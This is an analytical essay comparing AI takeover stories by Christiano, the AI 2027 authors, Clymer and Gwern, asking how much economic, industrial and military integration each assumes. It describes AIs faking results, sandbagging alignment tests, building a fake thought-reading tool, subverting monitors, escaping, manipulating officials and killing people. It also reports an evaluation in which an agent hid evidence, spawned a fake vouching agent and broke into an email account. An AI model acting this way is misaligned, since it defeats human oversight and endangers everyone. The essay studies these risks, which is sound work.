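# What AI takeover stories assume about economic, industrial and military integration

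## The four stories and what is being compared

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AIs gain control of the world and humans cannot regain it. Most writing on the subject makes general arguments. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of that literature, includes a typical example by Dung, who concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Two of his four premises are that developers will build AI with the wrong goals, because getting the goals right is an extremely hard technical problem, and that such an AI will try to disempower people, because power helps with almost any goal. A reader could accept all of this without learning which factories, ministries or armies the AI would have to control first.

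A few authors have written stories that try to fill in those steps. Four of these stories differ sharply in how much of the economy, industry and armed forces AI must already be running when humans lose control. Ordered roughly from most to least, they are Paul Christiano's accounts of gradual failure, the scenario *AI 2027*, Joshua Clymer's two-year takeover story and Gwern Branwen's "Clippy".

### What the authors say their stories are for

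Christiano works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. He wrote a first account of gradual failure in 2019 and a fuller narrative in 2021, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which companies and armies hand their work to AI systems that people can judge only by results. He describes the 2021 piece as informal, one of a series of gradually improving stories, and uses it to think through what would happen if alignment turned out to be hard. In the story, alignment is harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently and the outcome is worse. He guessed that the story sat at the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these three axes, which implies that he gave each departure very roughly a 10 to 20% chance. (Multiplying the three would give under 1%, but that assumes they are independent, and hard alignment and bad outcomes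 presumably go together.) In 2019 his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

Christiano also chose a version in which control fails late. He thinks failure would usually come somewhat earlier if the AIs were secretly working towards some other goal. He also suspects that a real society would be less unified than his fictional one and might fall into disorder well before automating so much.

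*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025, is a forecast written as a story with dated events. It follows a fictional company whose AI wins enough trust to be given influence over government, factories and weapons. It has two endings, and AI takes over only in the "race" ending. The team called the scenario their "best guess" and said their goal was "predictive accuracy". They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the scenario was the future that seemed most likely to the team, but that the real one would probably differ in many ways. In November 2025 the team added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates had been somewhat later.

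In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland clarified how literally to take "best guess". He said the team tried to pick the most likely option for the large questions, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, and then filled in details they knew to be individually improbable. He recalled giving the AI's particular goals perhaps a 10 or 20% chance. The team also avoided simply writing down the most likely event for each month. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, a story built from monthly best guesses would never include it, although the chance of it happening at least once in three years is about two in three.

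Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* in February 2025. In the story, an AI slips its developer's control, prepares weapons in hidden laboratories and sets states against each other. Clymer states that the story is "not a prediction" and that he does not expect progress to be so fast or AI so untamable. He describes it as a sample from the most devastating futures he finds plausible, not as pure fantasy. Partway through, he warns that his guesses about what follows are "probably wildly off". He carried on because he found it unsatisfying to assert that a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) would find some way to win.

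Gwern's *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), the next oldest single-author story after Christiano's, is openly fiction. In it, an AI escapes from a routine research experiment and spreads through stolen money and hijacked computers. Gwern wanted to help readers picture a "hard takeoff", a jump to vastly superhuman ability within days or weeks, using only effects that machine-learning researchers already knew about. He wrote that the story may help "stretch your imagination", but attached no probability to it.

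### Takeover with and without extinction

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a philosophy paper, defines it in nearly the same way. The definition covers quite different AIs. Christiano's systems keep trying to make things look good by standards that people set, and that causes the failure. Clymer's AI hides goals of its own.

Definitions of takeover vary more, mainly over how permanent and how deadly it has to be. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a definition of loss of control in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Only the cases where regaining control is impossible are takeovers, and the paper allows that people might survive even those but no longer matter. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety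 organisation Apollo Research, is narrower. It reserves its gravest category for events as severe and permanent as human extinction, and excludes disempowerment because its nature is so uncertain.

The wider definition of takeover, irreversible control by AI whether or not humans survive, works better for comparing the four stories. Christiano's story leaves open whether humans survive, ending with people "either dead or totally disempowered". The AI in *AI 2027* kills nearly everyone, but Lifland told AXRP that he puts the chance of a misaligned AI killing all humans below 50%, because keeping them alive would take so few resources. Many of his co-authors put that chance close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

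The two outcomes also require different things of the AI. To exterminate humanity, it needs a weapon that reaches almost everyone and a replacement for all the people who do work such as mining copper and repairing power lines. To disempower humanity, it can leave those people at their jobs, but it has to control a population that may object for as long as it needs their work.

### Integration and how an AI comes by control

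Integration is how much AI systems run the economy, industry, government and armed forces, or how much those institutions rely on them. An AI that decides which small businesses a bank will lend to is an example of economic integration. Industrial integration could be an AI that directs a warehouse's robots and orders its stock. Early in Christiano's story, AI helps the US Department of Defense decide which equipment to buy and how to deploy it, which is a modest form of military integration. Integration in government matters because an official who routinely follows an AI's advice gives it some influence over the economy, industry and the armed forces.

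An organization can use AI without relying on it. A warehouse might be able to go back to clipboards tomorrow if its AI failed, unless nobody there remembers how the place works. Competition can also create reliance. At one stage in Christiano's story, people still understand enough to shut the new factories down, but any country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. The different kinds of integration can also advance at different rates. By late 2026 in *AI 2027*, the companies that have best integrated AI are helping to lead a 30% rise in the stock market, while the Department of Defense's procurement process is still delaying its adoption of AI.

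How an AI gained control is a separate question. Sometimes people knowingly grant it control, by putting it in charge of a factory or asking it to advise a minister, and sometimes the AI seizes control by stealing money or hijacking computers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of research aims, similarly distinguishes between humans passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining the measures meant to keep them in check. Stix and colleagues likewise describe a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems either have acquired enough access to cause a loss of control or could acquire it independently.

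Their distinction between affordances and permissions helps with borderline cases. An affordance is something in an AI's environment that it can use to affect the world, and a permission is an authorisation to use it. Suppose a company gives an AI an email account so that it can arrange meetings. The account is an affordance, and the AI has permission to use it only for arranging meetings. If the AI uses the account to approve payments to itself, it has seized access, even though it didn't hack into anything. If it instead persuades its managers to let it approve payments, the access is granted, even if it persuades them dishonestly. The managers know what access they have given the AI, but they are mistaken about its goals.

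In Clymer's story, an AI founds biotechnology companies with real employees, a real board of directors and full legal standing. This fits neither description well, because nobody hacked the laboratories or knowingly gave them to an AI. It is secret build-up, in which an AI assembles laboratories, equipment or bases while the people involved do not know whom they serve. Secret build-up assumes that an AI can hire, pay and instruct people without arousing suspicion, which is a much weaker assumption than that the world has put AI in charge of its factories.

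### Before and after the point of no return

The point of no return is the moment in a story after which humans can no longer regain control. It can come long before anyone notices. Lifland places it in late 2027 in his team's scenario. The killing happens in 2030, and most of the robots and factories are built in between.

That gap matters for judging how much integration a takeover requires. Before the point of no return, people can still stop the AI, so anything it needs by then must come from human decisions or from theft and concealment. Afterwards nobody can stop it, so it can arrange whatever else it needs, with or without human help. A story can therefore contain an enormous robot economy (factories, mines and power plants that AI and robots run, and that mostly build more of the same) and still assume that fairly little was automated when humans lost.

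Where to place the point of no return is a matter of judgement, and readers may disagree. Clymer writes that humanity "has already lost" when his AI controls its developer's data centres and some scattered computers elsewhere, but has no finished weapons. He bases this on how capable the AI is. Someone less sure that a superintelligence could convert computers into physical power would place the point later, and so would count more of the subsequent events as requirements.

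### What the AI must have and what it would like to have

Not everything a fictional AI does is necessary to its success, and Clymer is unusually explicit about this. Once his AI has its weapons, it expects to beat the surviving militaries, but it first provokes a war between the United States and China to improve its odds. The AI would also have welcomed integration, with heads of state putting it into their armies and chief executives building the economy around it. It takes a more violent path than it would have liked because its rivals are catching up and it cannot wait.

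Gwern gives his AI a similar choice. If nobody has noticed its escape, it is more likely to succeed by lying low for years or even decades than by moving quickly. If somebody has noticed, delay is fatal because only one copy of it exists. The AI cannot tell which is true and decides to move fast. If it had moved more slowly, it might have looked for legitimate work, and the story might have been much more like one of the others.

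*AI 2027* is harder to sort. Its AI waits more than two years after the point of no return. Lifland explains that it loses almost nothing by waiting and wants to be extremely sure that it can survive on its own, though he added that the team had not thought much about the exact timing. Some of the delay is therefore caution. But an AI that intends to kill the people who maintain its hardware needs a way to manage without them, and the scenario does not show the minimum it would need.

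Where an author doesn't indicate whether an element is necessary, one can remove it and check whether the rest of the story still works. The test is imperfect, since removing one element often makes the story depend more on another. For example, without a war between the great powers, Clymer's AI would face fuller missile stockpiles and undamaged airbases. But the test still catches cases where a writer added something for vividness or for safety's sake and a reader took it for a precondition.

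### The question in two parts

One part of the question is whether the AIs in all four stories need the same things to take over, leaving aside what they merely prefer. For example, they might all need some way to neutralise armies and some way to keep computers running, and differ only in how they achieve this. The other part is whether a route that needs little integration is as plausible as one that needs a great deal. Even if the AIs' basic needs are the same, the routes may not be equally plausible, because one that needs less integration may require a more capable AI, faster scientific progress, or more luck in avoiding detection.

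The writers' confidence in their stories is not much help in ranking the routes, because they were not all trying to describe the most likely future. Kokotajlo's team were estimating what will probably happen. Clymer deliberately drew from the worst futures, and Christiano assumed that alignment is harder than he believed. A story can be unlikely to happen and still show the most likely way for a takeover to succeed if a misaligned AI attempts one. Comparing the routes fairly means assuming such an AI, at a stated level of ability, and asking what else would have to be true of the world for each route to work.

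## Christiano's stories: an economy and an army that people no longer understand

Paul Christiano's two stories require more integration than any of the others. By the time people lose control, AI systems run factories, investment funds, police forces and armies, and people have knowingly granted them nearly all of that access. *What failure looks like* (2019) describes one process in which institutions get better and better at hitting the wrong targets, and another in which AI systems that seek influence for themselves all stop cooperating during a crisis. Christiano opens by rejecting the stock image of a faster AI catastrophe, in which one malicious system surprises its makers and overpowers everybody else.

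### Measurable targets and influence-seeking systems

The first process depends on some goals being easier to measure than others. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for her. Similarly, lowering the number of reported crimes is an easier goal for police to measure than preventing crime. Machine learning widens the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goals, because it can search through enormous numbers of strategies for achieving any goal that can be scored.

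In this account, companies keep maximising profit until doing so mostly means manipulating customers, capturing regulators and stealing. Police forces learn to suppress complaints and hide their failures. Advisers convince investors that their money is doing good when it isn't. For a time people notice such problems and choose better measures, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to correct unaided. They hand that task to AI as well, and that AI pursues its own measurable target. Christiano doubts there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People would get richer for a while, and they could reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' goals were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

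The second process involves AI systems with goals of their own. Training tries out huge numbers of strategies and keeps the ones that perform well. A system that wants influence will perform well in order to get more of it. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target, which suggests training would produce them often. But training changes systems gradually, and a system might settle into doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

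Influence-seeking systems start out useful and look harmless. Now and then one misbehaves openly, such as an automated company that takes the money and runs. If people handle these small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten them into doing more. Meanwhile, people come to depend on automation so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed at once. This version's point of no return is purely a matter of how deeply automation is integrated. Past that point, an influence-seeking system has more to gain from what it would control after a collapse than from continuing to behave. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off the first failures, which cause other systems to fail, and frightened people make everything worse. Christiano also allows for a version without a visible collapse, in which generals find that their automated forces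 ignore an order and that whatever they would use to respond has the same problem.

Some readers concluded that these scenarios contained no robot armies. Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher, complained in the comments on *What failure looks like* that the wording encouraged this mistake. He argued that every effective army would be robotic by that stage, so a conflict with AI would involve military force that people could not overcome. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of the second process. But he expected failure to come before such an army could beat a united humanity, because there are "easier ways to fail than to win a clean war". In the first process, he thought a robot takeover would follow perhaps a year or so after things had gone badly wrong. Shulman suspected that this interval would barely exist, because people who still had fairly well-aligned AI would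 use it to repair the damage, and people who had lost the power to repair it would soon lose everything else.

### The 2021 story, step by step

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* describes the first process at length, starting with an economic boom. AI runs factories, warehouses, shipping and construction, and automated funds pay for computing clusters that robots then build. Investors can't tell whether it is a bubble, but they can see huge solar farms going up and don't want to miss out. Defence contractors use AI to design drones, and AI is expected to command them in battle because people won't be able to follow the fighting. The US defence establishment has no idea what a war would now look like. Its top priority is for the boom to go at least as fast in America as in China.

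After that, people can no longer judge the work directly. They can't say why one robot design is better than another, and the case for an investment may depend on a prediction about electricity prices that they can't understand. So they judge the work by its results. Shareholders get paid, the products sell, and American cities come through elaborate war games unharmed.

Early on, the AI systems fake some of their results. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to produce a strong quarterly report with no revenue behind it. In one war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages coming out of it are reassuring. These problems are not hard to fix. Auditors check other auditors, and satellites and hundreds of extra cameras back up the communication links. Developers also penalise any result that later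 turns out to be fraudulent, so the systems learn that a good report gains them nothing if someone exposes it the next year.

These fixes work for a long time, while the world around them gets harder to follow. Automated factories mostly make components for other automated factories. Automated procurement systems buy weapons from fully automated contractors, and even the people in charge of the resulting army don't understand it. At one point drones become able to steal, kidnap and extort without anyone being able to trace the crimes to a legal person. Governments respond with surveillance and bookkeeping that make someone answerable for each attack. As far as anyone can tell, the rules work, but nobody understands how, and AI systems maintain the records the rules depend on.

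Eventually people can't tell whether a factory is making widgets or weapons except by asking another AI. Inspectors who take one apart find masses of components and can't work out what they are for. Some AI auditors report that there is no problem. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way humans understand. People stop paying attention to the warnings.

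The story ends with a takeover that no report shows. AI systems plant security flaws in some sensors and physically destroy others, too fast for anything to detect. They seize the data centres, replace the training data with data that always show good news, and stop or kill the people who try to intervene.

Christiano doesn't say when recovery became impossible, but it was presumably well before the sensors failed, around the time people stopped designing the monitoring themselves. From then on, they had no independent way to learn that they should act.

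### Why integration causes the failure

In the 2021 story, businesses and governments put AI in the factories for their own reasons, without any AI scheming to get there. This creates the danger in two ways. The world becomes too complicated for people to check directly, so they have to train AI based on results. AI also comes to control so many machines that it can corrupt those results on a scale nobody can reverse.

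In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk at an alignment workshop, Christiano (2023) examined training more carefully. An AI trained on outcomes can cheat by flattering the person judging it, writing code that breaks the tests, falsifying logs, or tampering with a server so that no one can reconstruct what happened. In the most extreme case, AI systems collectively disempower everyone who might lower their scores. Christiano didn't expect an AI to escalate steadily to that extreme, because people would catch and punish the lesser forms of cheating. But punishment might teach the AI either not to cheat or to cheat only when nobody will ever be able to lower its score, and he said it was unclear which lesson training would produce. An AI that had learned to cheat selectively would have far more opportunities in the world of the 2021 story than in a warehouse that its manager understood.

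The story depends almost entirely on this integration. Without it, people could still evaluate a factory design on its merits, and an AI that wanted to corrupt every sensor would have no machines to do it with. In the same talk, Christiano considered what would happen if every deep-learning system of early 2023 turned against people at once, and thought people would probably be fine.

He also told the audience that he could drop almost any single element of his account and some risk would remain. That is true of takeover in general. He called it a possible source of risk that an AI might outmanoeuvre people in a world that had barely changed, but that would be a different story from the one he told. In 2023 he regarded very broad deployment before anything went wrong as part of the most likely scenario for catastrophe.

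In Christiano's variants on his 2021 story, AIs with different goals need to control less. In the main version the AIs want things to look good to people, so they have to corrupt all the sensors. An AI that cared only about the scores in its own training data would need to seize only the hardware it ran on. An AI with some unrelated goal, which behaved well in training to gain power later, could leave the sensors alone and would only have to stop people from taking back the resources it controlled. Failure would usually come earlier with either of these AIs, which implies less integration. Extra cameras would help much less against them, although Christiano thinks researchers would have more ways to solve the problem technically. He expected some researchers, for instance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to find his main version extremely implausible. He told it that way partly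 because he cares about outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI the right objective.

Christiano guessed that going from a "kind of weird" world to the singularity, the point at which technological change becomes explosively fast, would take 3 to 30 years, depending largely on where one starts counting. The story assumes about 3 years, which felt a bit fast to him. He thought a much faster transition would be much scarier, and a much slower one significantly less scary, mainly because people would have time to solve the problems.

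### What stops a country from halting

In the 2021 story, no country switches the new economy off by itself while people still can, because it fears becoming militarily irrelevant and its own AI systems can show it good forecasts of what would follow. The same pressure appears in the 2019 account, where some states do slow down and rapidly fall behind economically and militarily. Competition also limits which safety measures countries adopt. Americans accept the drone rules because they can tell the rules won't significantly reduce US competitiveness. A rule that slowed the factories would have been much harder to pass.

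The United States and China could still agree to stop together, since governments in the story do sign treaties against some of the worst abuses. But they see no strong reason to give up the boom. People are healthier and happier by every measure they have, they are moving into beautiful new homes, and it isn't clear what the harm is. The story therefore depends on the lack of a convincing warning about as much as on rivalry. A large and obvious disaster halfway through might well have led to an agreement.

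Christiano still worries about this kind of trap. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano thinks it would be particularly dangerous if the United States decided further development was unsafe after an adversary had already obtained the important technology. American officials would then have to choose between continuing development they considered dangerous and stopping while the other country went ahead.

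### The production web and gradual disempowerment

Andrew Critch, whose account Christiano called similar to his own in many ways, emphasizes competition between companies. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), businesses adopt software that first assists managers and later replaces them, and those that hold back fall behind. Heavily automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can show a court or a regulator that the firms are doing harm. By the time people are sure that the web isn't working in their interest, its facilities are too well defended and too essential to basic needs for anyone to shut down. The web then gradually uses up or destroys things that people need and machines don't, such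 as drinking water and arable land. Critch's story assumes about as much industrial integration as Christiano's, but less military integration. It also doesn't require the sensors to fail, because the firms can carry on in full view.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues go further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), describing how people could lose influence without any seizure of power. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they could not function without human participation. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. Once AI can do the work, that source of influence weakens, and formal protections such as voting may weaken with it. A government that gets its revenue from automated industry and its security from automated forces has less practical reason to keep its citizens content.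 Trouble in one area also spreads to others, for example when automated companies use their wealth to influence legislation. People lose influence here entirely through integration, which matters even more than in Christiano's stories. The individual AIs might do just what their owners ask, in which case they would not be misaligned in the ordinary sense. The problem is therefore related to takeover by misaligned AI but distinct from it, and evidence that AI systems behave well individually would not be enough to rule it out.

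### The objection that adoption is slow

All these accounts need AI to spread through a very large part of society, but organisations usually change slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, the world of the 2021 story might take decades to arrive, which would give people time to notice what was happening to them. Christiano had a similar doubt when he wrote the story, and listed as an open question whether we could really end up with "crazy factories" in the middle of nowhere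 that people only pretend to understand.

The usual reply is that competition speeds up adoption. A bank that takes ten years to reorganise itself around AI may lose its customers to a new bank that used AI in every role from the start. Christiano's new industrial centres likewise grow up in sparsely populated places, where there are few existing organisations to convert, and *AI 2027* gets a similar effect from special economic zones. This seems a good answer to the point about organisational habits. It's a weaker answer to other obstacles to construction, such as planning permission, grid connections and the supply of transformers, unless governments fear each other enough to remove them.

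Figures from 2026 partly support each side. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is rapid progress for thirteen months, but the index covers only work that is received and delivered as computer files, and it does not measure how much of that work clients now give to AI. The effects on the labour market are much smaller so far. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found no general loss of work, though employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed American jobs was 19% below that of their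 peers.

Physical work is further behind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed during 2027 and gives 2040 as a median date for full automation. Many AI forecasters would consider that late, but it is within Christiano's range of 3 to 30 years. In his 2023 talk, Christiano noted that yearly doubling takes AI's economic impact from billions of dollars to trillions fairly soon. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or about ten years.

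The slow-adoption objection is therefore a serious problem for the 3-year version of the story but only a minor one for a 15-year version. It also applies only to routes that need adoption. Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI and its abilities rise rapidly until it is more competent than any human expert. His opponent in the debate, Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%. On either estimate, there is a substantial chance that such AIs arrive while most of the economy still runs much as it does now, a case that Christiano's gradual stories don't cover.

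### The route Christiano describes in 2026

Christiano now talks about this case most. On 9 November 2026, in the first of that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, something like a coin flip if development continues as rapidly as possible. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" as humans do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or shortly afterwards.

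A week later he gave shorter-term figures in a podcast interview, published with a transcript as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He put the risk of takeover over the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers proceeded at full speed without precautions. He also gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless development slowed. His reasons for these estimates included hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he was speaking as a private citizen.

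His main short-term worry has shifted from a world full of automated factories to the automation of AI development. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him saying that AI companies are increasingly automating this work, which rapidly increases the amount and quality of labour that goes into it. In Toronto he described AI going from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. Almost nothing in the wider economy could reorganise in that time. According to Patel's summary, Christiano argued that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for people to compete with or control.

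The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises the route Christiano laid out in the interview. A swarm of rogue AI agents inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself out. Billions of superhumanly capable copies then take over the infrastructure of the internet and go on to overthrow the US government. In the terms used to compare the four stories, the first step relies on granted access, because the company has handed its research to the agents. The agents seize most of the access they need after that. The early steps require deep integration only inside one company.

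Christiano anticipated this shift in 2019, when he wrote that his account assumed reasonably broad deployment of AI, which became less likely the faster progress went. With fast enough progress, the same basic problems would occur within an AI lab rather than across the world, and his expectations would look more like the stock image he had set out to replace. He has since come to take much faster progress seriously, but the newer route doesn't contradict the older stories, which describe what happens when there is time to deploy AI broadly.

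Some of the old concerns carry over directly. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Christiano's worry that training rewards AI for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and that systems are learning to game the scoring. He gave an example from a UK AI Security Institute evaluation of Anthropic's Claude. To complete a task, an agent had posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer stood in its way, the agent hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email. This is much like the factory and its friendly auditors in the 2021 story, but it did not require an automated economy.

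He expects a more capable AI to use people in similar ways. In a Toronto lecture that Gibbs covered, he said it could recruit human allies and play groups with conflicting goals against one another. If a government then tried to shut AI down, the AI could create so much confusion that an ordinary person couldn't tell whether AI was causing the trouble or whether the government or a technology company was abusing it. People would see alarming reports but disagree about whom to blame, whereas in the 2021 story they fail to act because every report is good.

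The hardest step to picture is the one from controlling a company and the internet to defeating a state. Ajeya Cotra, another researcher on AI risk, has described a similar swarm taking over an AI company, and she relies on integration to explain this step. She suggests that governments and armed forces may by then fully depend on the company's systems, which would let the swarm seize hard power. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) quotes this passage and disputes it.

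## AI 2027: a trusted AI is given government, factories and weapons

The plot of *AI 2027* is close to Cotra's suggestion that governments and armies may already depend on a company's AI when it turns on them. In the scenario's "race" ending, officials, generals and investors give an AI one kind of power after another over about two and a half years, and by 2030 it runs nearly everything. Each time they consider giving it more, the last grant seems to have gone well and China is close behind.

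### 2027: research, security and advice

The fictional company, OpenBrain, uses each of its AI models to help build the next. Agent-4, which appears in September 2027, is a better AI researcher than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human thinking speed, and its staff can barely follow the work. Agent-4 also handles much of the company's daily business and its cybersecurity. OpenBrain needs strong security because Chinese spies stole an earlier model in February, and Agent-4 is a natural choice because it is a superhuman hacker. But Agent-4 is misaligned, and the job puts it in charge of looking for suspicious activity on the company's network.

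OpenBrain notices that something is wrong. Agent-3, the older model that monitors Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, as if they had been trying to do them badly. Tools that roughly read what the model is thinking about keep detecting thoughts of takeover and deception. The evidence is circumstantial, and China's leading AI company is only two months behind. After a whistleblower goes to the *New York Times*, government officials join company leaders on an oversight committee, which votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

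In the scenario's other ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies communicate. Researchers then question isolated copies about their past work, and the copies contradict one another because they can't coordinate their answers. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Because the two endings branch at this vote, comparing them is a rough test of what the takeover depends on. If the committee stops trusting this AI in October 2027, the AI never gains access to factories.

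In the race ending, Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, and secretly gives it the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of humans. It works out what evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure none appears. It builds a fake tool for reading its own thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test case but always reports that Agent-5's intentions are harmless. In November OpenBrain lets it work more independently on data centres, power plants, new products, lobbying and military research. By December, cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to it directly, and almost everyone with access does so for hours a day. Agent-5 begins to slant its advice and to broker favours between politicians.

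AI 2027 doesn't assume that Agent-5 has hypnotic powers of persuasion. It states in an appendix that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This seems to understate the skill required, since a typical lobbyist could hardly keep a divided committee satisfied while faking the safety tests. But officials also have ordinary reasons to rely on Agent-5, because its advice is very good and people who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do.

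### Why the AI stays in the data centre

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 could probably escape. As early as January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that the much weaker Agent-2 might be able to hack into other servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. *AI 2027* still treats escape as possible but not the most likely course. An AI that stays keeps gaining responsibilities and gets to design its successor. Escaping would put all of that at risk, because somebody would notice eventually.

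AI 2027 lists three reasons why its prediction that Agent-4 would stay in the data centre could be wrong. Agent-4 might fail to make its successor share its goals, in which case it would gain much less by staying. Getting caught trying to escape might do it little harm, because a company in a race might apply a hasty fix to the remaining copies and carry on. Copies outside the data centre could also move quickly and aggressively, without waiting for human approval.

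Their own plot supports the second reason, since OpenBrain catches Agent-4 misbehaving, applies quick fixes and carries on. But an escape would be much harder to explain away than odd test results. The case for staying also assumes that the company will keep offering the AI more power. An AI that expected to be replaced soon by a system it hadn't designed would have less to lose by leaving.

In August 2027, before Agent-4 exists, a small group of officials considers what to do if an AI goes rogue. They worry most that it will escape and ally itself with a foreign adversary. They agree with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for any data centre where someone detects suspicious activity. That might have worked against a clumsy AI, but by mid-2028 Agent-5 has completely subverted the monitoring, so nobody detects suspicious activity.

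### 2028 to 2030: factories, weapons and a treaty

By mid-2028 Agent-5 is far better than the best humans in every field. It still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. OpenBrain releases it to the public and it begins to transform the economy. People lose their jobs, but tax revenue grows so quickly that governments can be generous to them.

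Agent-5 then convinces American military leaders that China is using AI to build new drones and hypersonic missiles and to prepare a nuclear first strike. It promises weapons that can resist anything China produces within a few months. Despite their discomfort at taking humans out of the loop, the generals bring Agent-5 into the armed forces and the defence industry. Its proposals include undersea drones that follow enemy nuclear submarines, swarms of small attack drones, and Agent-5 itself as a strategist. The AIs in Beijing make the same argument to China's leaders.

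Military rivalry also drives the construction of factories. Both countries create special economic zones, where the government waives the usual regulations and an AI acts as central planner. Investors put in trillions of dollars. Displaced workers move there for very high salaries and do most of the work of building the first robot factories, while Agent-5 instructs them in every detail through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new capacity is used to make weapons and consumer goods, but most is used to expand capacity further. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month.

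Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, explains the reasoning behind the zones in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025). The team expects AI to become superintelligent in about a year, mostly through better software, so nearly everything outside the data centres, including the need for permits, would be the same as before. Giving the AIs some empty land, even desert, would let them build without fitting into the existing economy. Alexander expects the first robots to come from existing car factories with human staff, and he doesn't think those factories would be difficult to buy. In 2025, all American carmakers except Tesla had a lower combined market value than OpenAI.

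In 2029 the two countries agree to stop the arms race. Neither trusts the other, so their AIs propose that both sides replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, whose goal would be for both nations to flourish. According to an appendix, this could work between rivals because the replacement happens step by step, under inspection. If one country backs out when it is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, as well as everything on the other side. A real treaty would first require someone to verify the new AI's goals. In the story nobody can, and Consensus-1 carries out a private bargain between the two misaligned AIs.

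That bargain depends on China's AI being misaligned as well. In early 2028 only that AI understands what Agent-5 is doing, and an AI loyal to Beijing would presumably have raised the alarm. The assumption is plausible because the two companies train similar systems under similar pressure, so if one AI is misaligned, the other is more likely to be. It is still an extra condition, and a country with a trustworthy AI of its own would be a serious obstacle to Agent-5.

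After the treaty, the zones spread around the world and then over large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand into areas where people live. In mid-2030 it decides that people are too much in the way and kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Drones then hunt down the survivors in bunkers and submarines. Critics such as Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, doubt that the biological attack would succeed.

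### A need or insurance?

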